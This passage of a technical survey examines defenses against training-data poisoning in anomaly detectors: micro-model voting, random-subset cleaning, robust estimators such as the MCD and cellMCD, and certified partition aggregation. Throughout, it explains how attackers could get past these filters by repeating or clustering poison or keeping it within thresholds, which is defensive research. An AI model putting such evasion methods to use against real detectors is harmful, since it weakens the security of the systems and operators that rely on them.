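| 100 objections | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last rule is useless here because each packet's own model accepts it. Brodley and Friedl avoid this by never letting a model judge an item it was trained on, but an attacker could get around that by putting a second copy of the packet elsewhere in the data. Their three algorithms also learn from the same data, so the poison reaches all of them. The protection comes from the differences between the algorithms. The attacker has to send enough poison to mislead one of them under the consensus rule and two under the majority rule.

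Removing an item whenever any micro-model flags it makes poisoning hardest, but with 100 time slices it would also remove any distinctive content that was absent from just one three-hour slice. The rule is more practical with a few models that each train on a large random sample.

### Random subsets for images and tables

Yoon, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat*, built a method of this kind. It uses one-class classifiers, which are detectors that learn a boundary around a single class of normal data, and works in a loop:

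1. Divide the training data at random into five subsets and train a simple one-class classifier on each.
2. Let each classifier score all the training data and object to a fixed percentage of items with the highest scores.
3. Keep only the items to which no classifier objects.
4. Use the kept items to improve the neural network that turns raw data into features, then return to step 1 with the better features.

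When the network stops improving, a final classifier trains on the items that remain. Each round evaluates the full dataset again, so items removed earlier can return.

The main measure was AUC, the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal item, given here as a percentage. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the underlying detector scored 92.1 with clean training data and 83.6 when anomalies made up 10% of it. Cleaning the contaminated data raised the score from 83.6 to 89.9. On a dataset of network attacks with 2.5% contamination, cleaning nearly doubled the F1 score.

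Yoon and colleagues also compared two rules for removing items. With 6% contamination in the photographs, removing every item that any model flagged gave an AUC of 91.0, and removing only those that a majority flagged gave 89.3. The first rule also scored higher on a dataset of industrial products, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The strict rule removes many normal items. At a setting that caught 80% of the anomalies in the photographs, only 28% of the removed items were anomalies. For every 1,000 training images, 60 of them anomalous, the method would remove about 48 anomalies and 122 normal images. Yoon and colleagues concede that the rule may be too strict, but report that excluding the true anomalies was critical in their tests. Losing normal items would be harder to accept in network data, where a removed item may be the only example of a particular legitimate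 request.

The remaining anomalies are also a problem for some detectors. With 4% contamination, the method removed 80% of the anomalies and less than 20% of the normal images, so up to about 1% of the cleaned data was still anomalous. At 1% contamination, the nearest-neighbor detector in Ozbek and colleagues' industrial tests lost more than half of its score, and that level would be far too high for Anagram.

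The method normally requires the contamination share, since Yoon and colleagues set the percentage in step 2 to twice the true value. When the share is unknown, they estimate it with Otsu's method, which splits the scores into two groups that are each as uniform as possible. In their tests, this lowered the AUC on the photographs only slightly, from 91.0 to 90.6. But the split depends on the scores of all items, including any that an attacker has added.

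*Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also uses five random subsets but replaces the vote with an average. Each of the five models scores every training image, and the method keeps the 40% of images with the lowest mean scores. This doesn't require an estimate of the contamination share, but it discards most of the data. If 10% of the images are anomalous, the method removes at least 50 of every 90 normal ones.

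Zhang and colleagues explain why random subsets can work. Normal products look alike, so a model recognizes normal products it was not trained on. Defects vary, so a model that was trained on one scratch still flags a dent. The models therefore agree about normal images and disagree about anomalies. Zhang and colleagues define a measure of this disagreement, but their filter uses only the mean score.

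The results on Real-IAD, a collection of 150,000 images of industrial parts, are less favorable than they first appear. The table shows the AUC for detecting defective images. SoftPatch filters out suspect image regions, while PatchCore assumes the training data is clean.

| Contamination | Zhang and colleagues | SoftPatch | PatchCore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.4 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| 10% | 91.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
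| 20% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| 40% | 87.0 | 89.3 | 88.1 |

The new method starts highest but loses more than either alternative as contamination increases. Its lead at 10% probably comes from Dinomaly, the strong detector it uses in both stages. The comparison does not include Dinomaly trained on uncleaned data, so it can't show how much the cleaning contributed. In a separate test, dividing the data left fewer anomalies in the cleaned set than using a single model, and five subsets worked better than three or seven.

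An attacker can easily break the assumption behind both methods by repeating the same anomaly, because random division gives every subset about the same proportion of copies as the full dataset. If one copy is enough to corrupt a model, it takes about 11 copies on average to reach all five subsets. Corrupting the simple classifiers that Yoon and colleagues use for cleaning would take more copies, because they fit a mean and a spread, but dividing the data would not reduce the proportion of poison that each one learns from.

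### Overlapping windows and training histories

Ulmer, Zgraggen and Goren Huber (2023), in *A Generic Machine Learning Framework for Fully-Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, use overlapping time windows for a different comparison. They ask how much a model's error on an item depends on whether the model trained on it. Each model learns to reproduce its own window and then tries to reproduce every item in the recording. The score of an item is

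S = (mean error of models that did not train on it) − (mean error of models that did)

after rescaling the errors of each model. A normal item has many similar neighbors, so training on it makes little difference and S is close to zero. For an anomaly, the difference should be large.

The main test used sound recordings of fans, pumps, slide rails and valves, joined together so that each machine ran normally, broke down and then recovered. Faulty periods made up 11% to 29% of the data. Ulmer and colleagues measured how well the scores separated faulty from normal recordings, using average precision, where 1 is perfect. For pumps with moderate background noise and PCA as the model, training on everything gave 0.71, training only on normal recordings gave 0.84, and the new score gave 0.99. The new score can outperform clean training because it also uses information from the faults. For valves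 with heavy noise, it barely helped, raising average precision from 0.12 to 0.14. The tests did not include training a detector on the cleaned data.

In these tests, the faults came in one long period or three short ones, and the design depends on such clusters. Ulmer and colleagues smooth the scores with a moving average over ten items, which shrinks the score of an isolated anomaly to about a tenth. They leave isolated anomalies to future work. An attacker who spreads copies of an item over all the windows causes a bigger problem than smoothing does. A model that did not train on one copy trained on another, so both error terms are low and S is close to zero.

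A second test used simulated aircraft engines that wear out gradually. Only about 20% of the data came from fully healthy operation. The scores tracked the engines' true condition well, but averaging the errors of all the models worked about as well. Slow wear is easier to detect than thinly spread poison because a worn engine differs from the same engine in earlier windows, whereas a patient attacker can put the same poison into every window.

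Masakuna and colleagues train an autoencoder on all the data, without dividing it, and judge each item by its history over ten iterations of early training. If sₜ is the cosine similarity between an item and its reconstruction after iteration t, the item's score is the standard deviation of the changes sₜ − sₜ₋₁. An isolation forest then picks out the unusual scores by finding those that a few random cuts can separate from the rest.

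On ten datasets, six of them tabular, cleaning raised the detectors' F1 scores by 11.2% on average. Gains varied widely. On a network intrusion dataset, the F1 score of the local outlier factor rose from 0.18 to 0.76, while that of an autoencoder stayed at 0.93. Masakuna and colleagues report that the method kept at least 90% of the normal items, but it also removed items from data without anomalies and performed poorly when contamination exceeded about 23%.

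They name stealthy poisoning as one of the threats that motivate their work, but in their experiments they contaminated each dataset with a random sample of its own anomalies. Identical poison items would have identical training histories, so they would lie together rather than in the sparse regions where the method looks for anomalies. The timing of the poisoning would make no difference, because the method doesn't use arrival times.

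### Learning from suspected anomalies

All of these methods discard what they consider abnormal. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, keep the suspected anomalies and train on them as examples of what normal data does not look like. The detector has two loss functions with shared parameters. One is low when the detector treats an item as normal, and the other is low when it treats the item as abnormal. Training alternates between two steps:

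1. Rank the items by the difference between their two losses and label the most suspicious ones as anomalies, up to an assumed contamination share.
2. Adjust the detector to lower the first loss for the items labeled normal and the second for those labeled anomalous.

The labels can change each round. A softer version treats each suspected anomaly as half normal and half abnormal, in case the label is wrong.

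With 10% contamination in CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave an AUC of 91.3, cleaning by the method of Yoon and colleagues gave 93.5, and the new method gave 94.9. Clean training data would have given 95.7. The new method also did better on most of 30 tabular datasets. An error of five percentage points in the assumed contamination share reduced the AUC of the stricter version by at most 1.4%.

Wrong labels can do more damage here than in a method that removes items. If a vote removes a legitimate request, the detector learns nothing from it, but if this method mislabels the request, it trains the detector to treat it as an attack. On surveillance video with 20% contamination, the stricter version scored 59.6 and the softer version 79.2, compared with 76.0 for ordinary training. The method also assigns labels as part of training, so an operator can't simply use a cleaned dataset to train another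 detector.

The studies in this section divide and judge the data in different ways, but none tested its method against contamination chosen by an adversary who knew the method.

| Method | Division of the data | What happens to suspect items | Contamination in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodley and Friedl | four parts, three algorithms | removed if most or all models object | random swaps between similar classes |
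| Yoon and colleagues | five random subsets | removed after any objection | anomalies sampled from the datasets |
| Ulmer and colleagues | overlapping time windows | ranked for removal by the difference in errors | machine faults in blocks, simulated wear |
| Zhang and colleagues | five random subsets | removed unless the mean score is in the lowest 40% | images of real defects at fixed shares |
| Masakuna and colleagues | none | removed if the training history is unusual | anomalies sampled from the datasets |
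| Qiu and colleagues | none | used as examples of anomalies | sampled anomalies, some with random noise added |

The results are good evidence about accidental contamination, where anomalies are varied and nobody has arranged them, but little evidence about poison that someone repeats on purpose. Cretu and colleagues ran a much smaller test, but they put an attack packet in every slice, which was the arrangement their method handled worst.

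### Guarantees that count poisoned items

Dividing the data can also give a mathematical guarantee that holds however the attacker designs the poison. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) showed this for classifiers trained on labeled examples. The method assigns each training item to one of many subsets by a hash, a number computed from the item's content, and trains one classifier on each subset without a cleaning step. The classifiers then vote on each new item, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction.

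Adding or deleting one training item changes only one subset and therefore at most one vote. If n₁ classifiers vote for the winning class and n₂ for the runner-up, each changed vote narrows the gap by at most two, so the result is safe as long as the number of changed items r satisfies

r < (n₁ − n₂) / 2.

With 90 votes against 10, an attacker would need to add or delete at least 40 items to change the outcome. This minimum depends on using a hash to assign items to subsets, because with a random shuffle of the whole dataset, adding one item could move many others to different subsets.

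The guarantee covers only small amounts of poison. For at least half of the test images, it held against more than 500 added images on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, but only nine on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. It also ensures only that the poison does not change the answer, which may already have been wrong.

There seems to be no published guarantee of this kind for anomaly detectors, and none of the cleaning methods above comes with one. But the counting argument does not require labels. Suppose 100 micro-models screened live traffic directly and raised an alert whenever more than 50 of them flagged a packet. If 90 would flag a certain attack without poisoning, 39 poison packets could not prevent the alert, whatever they contained. Time slices would work as well as a hash, because each packet falls into exactly one slice. Their boundaries would have to be fixed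 in advance, because with the automatic slice lengths, extra traffic in one slice can shift all the later ones. Screening every packet with 100 models would also take a lot of computation.

The original vote avoids that extra work by training a single sanitized model, but the guarantee does not extend to that model. The count limits how many votes the poison can change, but not how much damage a packet does if the vote keeps it. Anagram can learn an attack from one packet, so a guarantee for the final detector would also need a limit on the influence of each training item.

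Even the direct vote would give a busy public server only weak protection, because the server cannot limit an outsider to 39 packets.

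## Estimators that limit what a minority of points can do

Robust estimators limit the influence of each training item, unlike Anagram's training. They suit detectors that describe normal data by a center and a spread, such as the usual pressure in a pipe and how much it varies. The estimators ignore the order of the readings, so within one training run an attacker gains nothing by spreading poison over time. The damage depends on the fraction ε of readings that are poisoned and on where they lie relative to the clean readings.

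### Mean, median and trimmed mean

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of the data that can move the estimate without limit when replaced with arbitrary values. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives it as 1/n for the mean of n readings, because one large enough value can move the mean anywhere. In a large dataset, that is practically 0%. The median, the middle value of the sorted readings, has a breakdown point of about 50%, which is the highest possible because uncorrupted readings have to be in the majority.

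The trimmed mean, a compromise between the mean and the median, drops a fixed share of the readings at each end and averages the rest. If it drops 10% at each end, it breaks down once more than 10% of the readings are bad and lie on the same side.

In this example, one sensor gives eight genuine readings: 9.7, 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3. An attacker adds two more, either both at 20 or both at 10.5. The last column of the table gives the breakdown point in large datasets.

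| Estimator | No poison | Two readings of 20 | Two readings of 10.5 | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.00 | 12.00 | 10.10 | 0% |
| Trimmed mean, 10% at each end | 10.00 | 11.29 | 10.10 | 10% |
| Trimmed mean, 20% at each end | 10.00 | 10.08 | 10.08 | 20% |
| Median | 10.00 | 10.05 | 10.05 | 50% |
| Standard deviation | 0.20 | 4.22 | 0.27 | 0% |
| Scaled median absolute deviation | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |

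Trimming 10% at each end removes only one of the two readings of 20, so the trimmed mean is still far off. Trimming 20% removes both. The median hardly moves, but when the data are clean and normally distributed, it takes about 57% more readings for the median to be as precise as the mean.

### Masking

A common rule flags a reading if it lies more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. With two poisoned readings at 20, the mean is 12.0 and the standard deviation about 4.2, so each of them is only

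(20 − 12.0) / 4.22 = 1.9

standard deviations out, and the rule accepts them. The poison has pulled the mean toward itself and inflated the standard deviation. Statisticians call this masking. In the opposite error, swamping, outliers distort the fit so much that good readings look abnormal.

The rule wouldn't catch the poison at 2,000 or 2 million either. If k of n readings lie at the same distant point, their score can't exceed

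√((n − k)(n − 1) / (n·k)),

which is 1.9 for two readings out of ten. In a large dataset the limit is √((1 − ε)/ε). An attacker who supplies 14% of the data and puts all of it at one distant point therefore never triggers the rule.

The remedy is to measure distance with estimators that the poison can't distort as easily. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the readings from their own median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation on normally distributed data. In the example, the median is 10.05 and the MAD is 0.20, or 0.2965 after scaling. A reading of 20 then scores

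(20 − 10.05) / 0.2965 = 33.6

and is far above any reasonable threshold. *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) describes the same substitution for data from cloud services.

### Poison inside the accepted range

With the two poisoned readings at 10.5, each has a robust score of 1.5, so the rule accepts them, and the mean of the accepted readings moves from 10.0 to 10.1. In general, if a share ε of the data lies c standard deviations from the honest center, it moves the mean by ε·c standard deviations. An attacker who supplies 10% of the data and stays within 2.5 standard deviations can move the mean by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

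The poison affects the median and the MAD too. Without it, the robust rule accepts readings from 9.44 to 10.56. With it, the range widens to 9.31 to 10.79, so a reading of 10.7 now passes. The range is the same whether the poison lies at 10.5 or at 20, because the median and the MAD depend on how many readings lie on each side, and hardly at all on how far out the extreme ones are.

The breakdown point doesn't describe such shifts, since it covers only movement without limit. The median shifts upward the most when all the poison lies above the honest readings. The new median is then the value that a share 1/(2(1 − ε)) of the honest readings lie below. For normally distributed readings, this is a shift of 0.14 standard deviations at ε = 10%, 0.32 at 20% and 0.97 at 40%. These shifts are modest for a single fit, but they can add up if a detector repeatedly refits on data it has accepted. They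 can also add up across many variables, a problem that researchers address with spectral filters.

A detector like Payl could gain from this approach. In the earlier example with a single byte value, attacks in 1% of packets cut the distance of the next attack from 40 standard deviations to fewer than 10. With the median and the MAD, the distance would stay above 39 if the byte's share in normal packets follows a Gaussian distribution. The 65 packets that defeat the vote on www1 would have almost no effect on a median.

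Many byte values don't occur in most packets, however. The median and MAD of their frequencies are both zero, so any packet that contains them looks extremely strange. Anagram can't use these estimators, because a set of n-grams has no center or spread.

### Distances in several variables

Checking each variable separately misses unusual combinations. Suppose the flow and the pressure in a pipe normally rise and fall together. High flow with low pressure might indicate a leak even if both values are ordinary by themselves. The Mahalanobis distance takes such relationships into account:

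d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is a reading of all the variables, μ is the center, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the variance of each variable and how each pair varies together. If flow and pressure have a correlation of 0.9, a reading 1.5 standard deviations above average in both has a distance of about 1.5, while a reading 1.5 above in flow and 1.5 below in pressure has a distance of 6.7.

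The ordinary mean and covariance matrix both have a breakdown point of 0%, so masking occurs here too. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) shows this with 13 chemical variables measured on 59 Italian wines. The ordinary distances flagged none of the wines, while the robust distances clearly exposed seven. Nobody could have found these seven by looking at a plot, because there were too many variables.

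### The minimum covariance determinant

The robust version in the wine test was the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984. The user chooses a number h between n/2 and n, where n is the number of readings. The MCD then looks for the h readings whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, meaning the subset that fills the smallest volume. The mean of this subset becomes the center, and its covariance matrix, multiplied by a correction factor, becomes the spread.

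Trying all possible subsets would take far too long, so most software uses an approximation called FAST-MCD:

1. Draw p + 1 readings at random, where p is the number of variables, and calculate their mean and covariance matrix.
2. Measure the distance of all n readings from this first estimate and keep the h closest.
3. Calculate the mean and covariance matrix of these h readings, measure all the distances again, and keep the h closest. This concentration step, or C-step, never increases the determinant.
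4. Repeat this from many random starts with only two C-steps each, then continue with the ten best results until they stop changing.
5. Choose the result with the smallest determinant.

The starts are small because a small sample is more likely to contain no bad readings. The chance is (1 − ε)^(p + 1), which for 20% contamination is 8.6% with ten variables but only about one in 23,000 with 44. C-steps can recover from a start that contains a few bad readings, but *A Stability Framework for Parameter Selection in the Minimum Covariance Determinant Problem* (2024) points out that the algorithm finds only a local optimum. The estimate the software returns is therefore not guaranteed to have the breakdown point of the exact MCD. A later algorithm, DetMCD, replaces the random draws with six fixed starting estimates, and is faster and less sensitive to outliers that all lie at one point. *Real-time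 outlier detection for large datasets by RT-DetMCD* (2019) adapts it to large datasets.

### Subset size, reweighting and cutoff

The MCD's breakdown point is (n − h + 1)/n for data without special structure, as long as h is at least slightly more than n/2. Keeping about half the readings gives a breakdown point of nearly 50%, and keeping three quarters lowers it to 25%.

Using a small subset discards good data, which makes the MCD less precise. Hubert and colleagues cite the efficiency of its variance estimates relative to the ordinary covariance matrix on clean, normally distributed data. With two variables, the efficiency is 6% when the MCD keeps half the readings, so it needs about 17 times as much data for the same precision. Keeping three quarters raises the efficiency to 26%.

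Reweighting recovers much of the lost efficiency. After the first fit, the method measures each reading's distance from the robust center, then recalculates the mean and covariance matrix from all readings below a cutoff. The usual cutoff is √χ²(p, 0.975), the distance that 97.5% of normally distributed readings fall within. This is about 2.7 for two variables and 8.0 for 44. With half the readings in the first subset, reweighting raises the efficiency from 6% to 45.5% for two variables and from 20.5% to 82% for ten. According to *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008), the breakdown point stays the same.

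Reweighting also readmits poison that lies close to the honest data. In the sensor example, the MCD with h = 8 picks the eight honest readings whether the poison is at 20 or 10.5. Reweighting then keeps out the readings of 20, but those of 10.5 score less than 2, below the cutoff of 2.24 for one variable, so they return and move the mean to 10.1 again.

The same cutoff is too low for raising alerts on live data. Even on perfectly normal data, it flags 2.5% of readings, or 2,160 a day for a sensor system that records once per second. Hubert and colleagues add that it often flags more in practice.

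The MCD also needs a subset with more readings than variables, because otherwise every determinant is zero. Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five readings per variable, which is 220 for the 44 variables of the water treatment data. Plants record that many within minutes, but those readings would cover only a small part of normal operation. For Payl's 256 byte values, the minimum would be about 1,280 packets for each payload length, which rare lengths may never reach. Rousseeuw and Hubert advise other methods for more than about 20 variables. One is the minimum regularized covariance determinant, which mixes a fixed matrix into the covariance matrix so that its determinant can't be zero.

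### A poison share set too low or too high

Choosing h amounts to guessing the poison share. *Data-Adaptive Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation* (Li and Jin, 2026) measured how much error a wrong guess adds, using a fast approximation of the MCD. The table gives the error of the covariance matrix after reweighting, measured by Stein loss (lower is better), for 2,000 simulated readings of 200 variables. The honest data had a different distribution in each row, so figures are comparable only within a row.

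| Simulated data | About half kept | Three quarters kept | h chosen from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contamination | 13.3 | 11.9 | 10.7 |
| 30% of readings in a tight, distant clump | 94.4 | 11,520 | 95.1 |

If an operator prepares for heavy contamination and there is none, the error is about 24% higher than with the best choice. Preparing for too little contamination is far worse. When 30% of the readings are bad and the subset must hold 75%, at least one in fifteen of its members is bad. If the bad readings form a clump, they stretch the estimated spread so much that reweighting fails to remove them. When the outliers pointed in random directions, reweighting removed them and the larger subset performed well. Varied accidental errors behave more like the random outliers, while an attacker can easily produce a clump by repeating one reading.

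Li and Jin's own method chooses the subset size h from the data. It enlarges the subset step by step and records the squared distance of the nearest reading still outside. This distance tends to rise while the subset takes in normal readings. Once the subset has to take in outliers, they increase its spread and the distance falls. The method picks the first peak that stands out over a window of 8% of the readings on either side. On average, it kept 89.4% of the data when 10% was bad and 69.9% when 30% was bad.

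On satellite radar data with 1,573 readings and eight documented outliers, the adaptive method and both fixed subset sizes excluded all eight, but the fixed sizes removed 108 readings in total and the adaptive method only 51. The peak depends on a gap between clean and bad readings, which the simulations always included. Poison that blends into the edge of the clean data would probably leave no clear peak.

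### Normal data without a single center

The theory of the MCD assumes that unpoisoned readings form a single elliptical cloud that is densest in the middle. Many systems don't produce such data. Suppose no one has poisoned a pump's data, and its flow averages 50 liters per second by day and 10 at night, with a standard deviation of 1 in each period. Daytime readings make up 60% of the data.

If the MCD keeps half the readings, it fits only the day readings. Every night reading is about 40 standard deviations from the center, so the detector flags all of them, which is 40% of normal operation. If it keeps three quarters, the tightest subset must include some night readings. These widen the estimated spread so much that reweighting includes both regimes, giving a center of 34 and a standard deviation of about 20. A flow of 30, which the pump never produces in normal operation, then looks almost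 perfectly normal.

An operator who knows the regimes can fit a separate model to each. This solves the problem in this example but makes poisoning easier, because the attacker can concentrate on the smaller regime. If 10% of all readings are poison and they arrive only at night, about 22% of the night data is poison. For data with a more complicated shape, a version of the MCD uses kernels, functions that measure similarity between readings and allow curved boundaries.

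On-off devices cause a different failure. If a valve is closed in 80% of the readings and h is three quarters of them, the MCD can choose a subset in which the valve never opens. The valve's variance in that subset is zero, so the covariance determinant is zero, its smallest possible value. The Mahalanobis distance is then undefined, and software that works around this may treat every reading with the valve open as abnormal.

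The full formula for the breakdown point covers this case. Let k be the largest number of readings that lie on one flat surface, such as all the readings with the valve closed. The breakdown point is then

min(n − h + 1, h − k) / n.

If the valve is closed in 70% of the readings, the breakdown point falls from 25% to 5%. An attacker who can only add readings, not replace them, would need the added ones to make up about 17% of the data, still well below 25%.

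Rare legitimate states may be flagged in any case, because a robust fit describes the majority. Rousseeuw and Hubert give an astronomy example in which a robust line through 47 stars leaves out four giants, which were measured correctly but belong to a different population. Rousseeuw and Hubert therefore advise investigating outliers before deciding what to do with them. An automatic detector has no such step, so a maintenance mode that takes up 2% of the time will trigger an alert whenever it runs, much like the monthly billing job under micro-model voting.

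### Performance in anomaly detection

In the industrial tests by Ozbek and colleagues, the MCD scored lowest of all the detectors on clean data, and contamination lowered its score more than that of PCA, which isn't a robust method. The contamination stayed well below the usual breakdown points of 25% and 50%, so a high breakdown point doesn't ensure good detection, or even a small drop in score under contamination. The cause may be the structure of the data, since a water treatment plant moves through several states and its pumps and valves switch on and off, but Ozbek and colleagues did not test that explanation.

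Robust estimators do better in simulations, where the honest data has the assumed shape. In *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (2026), contamination made the ordinary covariance matrix much less accurate, while the MCD and other robust estimators remained stable. The MCD beat the paper's new streaming methods when the bad readings were widely scattered, but lost to them when the bad readings had a smaller spread than the honest ones. This is plausible because the MCD searches for a small volume, and a tight clump of bad readings close to the honest data takes up little volume.

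Developers also apply the MCD to features extracted by neural networks. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) fits a one-class detector this way in case some training samples are bad, and offers a second version of the estimator for samples in which only some features are wrong.

### Bad cells instead of bad rows

The MCD treats each row of the data as entirely good or entirely bad. In a plant with many sensors, one faulty value may appear in an otherwise correct row. *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* (2009) introduced a model for this, in which each cell of the table can be bad independently of the others. If a share ε of the cells is bad and there are d variables, the share of rows with at least one bad cell is

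1 − (1 − ε)ᵈ.

With 100 sensors and 1% of cells bad, 63% of rows contain at least one bad cell. The MCD then can't find a clean majority of rows, although 99% of the cells are correct. In the water treatment data, which has 44 variables, bad values in 1.6% of cells would affect half the rows.

Replacing the MCD with another affine equivariant estimator wouldn't help. An estimator is affine equivariant if its result adapts correctly when someone changes the units or rotates the axes. *Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) shows that, for data with d variables, every covariance estimator with this property breaks down when about 1/d of the cells in each column are bad, and that the same limit applies to estimates of the center. Suppose there are 100 sensors, and someone changes sensor 1 in the first 1% of the rows, sensor 2 in the next 1%, and so on, choosing each value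 so that the readings in every row add up to one million. Because all the rows now satisfy this equation, an affine equivariant estimate of the center has to satisfy it too. The estimate is therefore far from the true center, although only 1% of the values in each column have changed.

Cellwise estimators lack this property and assess individual values (cells). Checking each variable separately is the simplest method, but it misses values that are strange only in combination with others. DDC (Detect Deviating Cells) instead predicts each value from related variables and flags it if the prediction is far off. *Robust estimation of multivariate location and scatter* (2014) proposes a two-step estimator that marks suspicious cells as missing, then fits a robust center and covariance matrix to the remaining data.

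Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2022), in *The Cellwise Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimator*, combine detection and fitting in a method called cellMCD. It minimizes

−2 log L + Σⱼ qⱼ · (number of flagged cells in variable j),

where L measures how well the unflagged cells fit a normal distribution. The second term is a penalty that stops the method from flagging too much. The algorithm alternates between two steps until the result settles. It first predicts each cell from the trusted cells in the same row and flags those that are more than about 2.57 standard deviations off. Then it treats the flagged cells as missing and estimates the center and covariance matrix again. At least 75% of the cells in every column must remain unflagged, which gives a breakdown point of about 25% of the cells per column.

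In data on 295 cars, cellMCD found real errors. The source listed a Chevrolet Volt at 86 horsepower instead of 149, and a Peugeot 107 at 210 kilograms instead of 800. The method predicted 757 kilograms from the Peugeot's other characteristics.

These methods mainly address faulty equipment and intruders who can alter individual sensor values. Someone who sends packets to a web server adds whole rows instead. An intruder who controls a single sensor also produces a different pattern, with all the bad cells in one column. If more than a quarter of that sensor's values are false, cellMCD can't flag them all.

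Hubert and colleagues say in their 2026 review that most cellwise covariance estimators are practical only up to about 20 variables. For larger systems, they describe methods that first reduce the data to a few main patterns. MacroPCA and cellPCA do this while limiting the effect of both bad cells and bad rows, and cellRCov builds a covariance matrix from the result. Faster methods that combine robust correlations between pairs of variables work well when the errors are not deliberately arranged, but Hubert and colleagues expect them to do worse against more adversarial errors.

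Raymaekers and Rousseeuw tested cellMCD on simulated data drawn from a normal distribution, with 10% or 20% of the cells replaced, and they describe the method as very robust against adversarial contamination. However, cellMCD usually treats a value as genuine if it lies within 2.57 standard deviations of its prediction, so an intruder who knows this rule can keep each false value within that limit.

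## Filters against attackers who know them

Attackers can get around other filters besides CellMCD by learning their rules. If a filter removes all the poison in an experiment, that shows only that it works against the poison the experimenters tried. Showing that no poison making up the same share of the data could do harm requires a proof, or at least a determined search for poison that gets through.

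Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, found that none of the existing attacks they tried got past a set of common filters. They then designed three attacks to get past those filters, and on some datasets these did a lot of damage whichever filter was in use.

### Five filters on labeled data

The model under attack was a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes of labeled examples with a flat boundary. Before training, a filter discarded the 5% of each class that looked most anomalous. Koh and colleagues tested five filters, one at a time:

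- the distance filter removes points far from the mean of their class;
- the slab filter measures that distance only along the line through the two class means;
- the loss filter trains a classifier on all the data and removes the points it fits worst;
- the singular-vector filter finds the main directions in which the data varies and removes points that lie far outside them;
- the nearest-neighbor filter removes points far from their fifth-nearest neighbor.

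The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The attacker could add three points for every 100 clean ones, or about 2.9% of the combined data, and chose their features and labels. Each filter removed more points than the attacker added, so it could in principle have caught all the poison. The last column of the table gives the error under whichever filter limited the damage most.

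| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Error, clean data | Error, poisoned and filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam) | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 (handwritten digits) | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | almost unchanged |

Finding such poison took little effort. The fastest attack needed 27 seconds on two processor cores to push the error on Enron to 17%.

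The classifier for the digits 1 and 7 resisted attack because the two classes are easy to separate. Earlier work by Steinhardt and others calculated an upper limit on the harm any attack could do despite the distance and slab filters. When only a small share of the data was poisoned, the limit was low for these digits and, to a lesser extent, for Dogfish. The broad claim can therefore hold for particular data, but it failed for the same digits when the attacker could add 30 points per 100 clean ones. A specialized attack then raised the error by 39 percentage points.

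Real attackers usually know less than the one in these tests. Koh and colleagues also tried their Enron poison on classifiers that used a different loss function or a shorter training run than the attacker had assumed. The loss filter then reduced the damage considerably. The attacks remained effective against the other filters, so keeping the model secret added little protection there.

### Why clustered poison passes

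Most filters flag points that have little in common with the rest of the data. An attacker can evade them by adding several poisoned points that resemble each other. Six identical points each have five neighbors at distance zero, so the nearest-neighbor filter keeps them however far they are from the clean data. The loss filter is vulnerable because fitting a clump reduces a classifier's total loss more than fitting one stray point does, and once the classifier fits the clump, the poison no longer has a high loss. A clump can also shift one of the main directions of the data toward itself, and the singular-vector filter then treats it as part of the normal pattern.

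The attacker can cluster the poison points without losing any influence over the classifier. Koh and colleagues prove that copies of only two points, one in each class, can do anything to a linear support vector machine that many different poison points can. The proof assumes that the set of points the filter accepts is fixed and convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members. Removing duplicates would be a weak defense, since the attacker can make the copies distinct by adding a little random noise.

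The nearest-neighbor, loss and singular-vector filters fail in this way because they learn what is normal from data that already contains the poison. The distance and slab filters are harder to distort, since 3% of points within the accepted region can't move a class mean very far. Poison that Koh and colleagues designed using filters fitted only to clean data was almost as effective against the filters fitted to poisoned data. Against the distance and slab filters, the attacker therefore mostly relies on points that a filter fitted to clean data would also accept.

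With more poison, the poison's effect on the filter becomes important. At 30 poison points per 100 clean ones, one of the attacks raised the error on the digits by 1.1 percentage points when the attacker ignored how the poison would shift the filter, and by 7.5 points when the attacker accounted for it.

### What carries over to unlabeled detectors

All these experiments used labeled classification tasks. The attacker could attach false labels to the poison, and succeeded by causing more errors on ordinary test data. An anomaly detector has no labels to falsify, and its attacker usually wants it to accept one kind of attack rather than to perform badly in general. The error figures therefore don't apply to anomaly detectors, and neither does the proof that two points are enough.

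The argument about clustering does carry over, because the nearest-neighbor and singular-vector filters don't use labels to score points. A detector trained without labels may even be easier to attack. The nearest-neighbor detector in Ozbek and colleagues' industrial tests scores a reading by its distance to the fifth-nearest training point, as the filter does. If an attacker adds six copies of an attack reading to a dataset of any size, the filter keeps them, and the detector then gives the next copy the most normal score possible.

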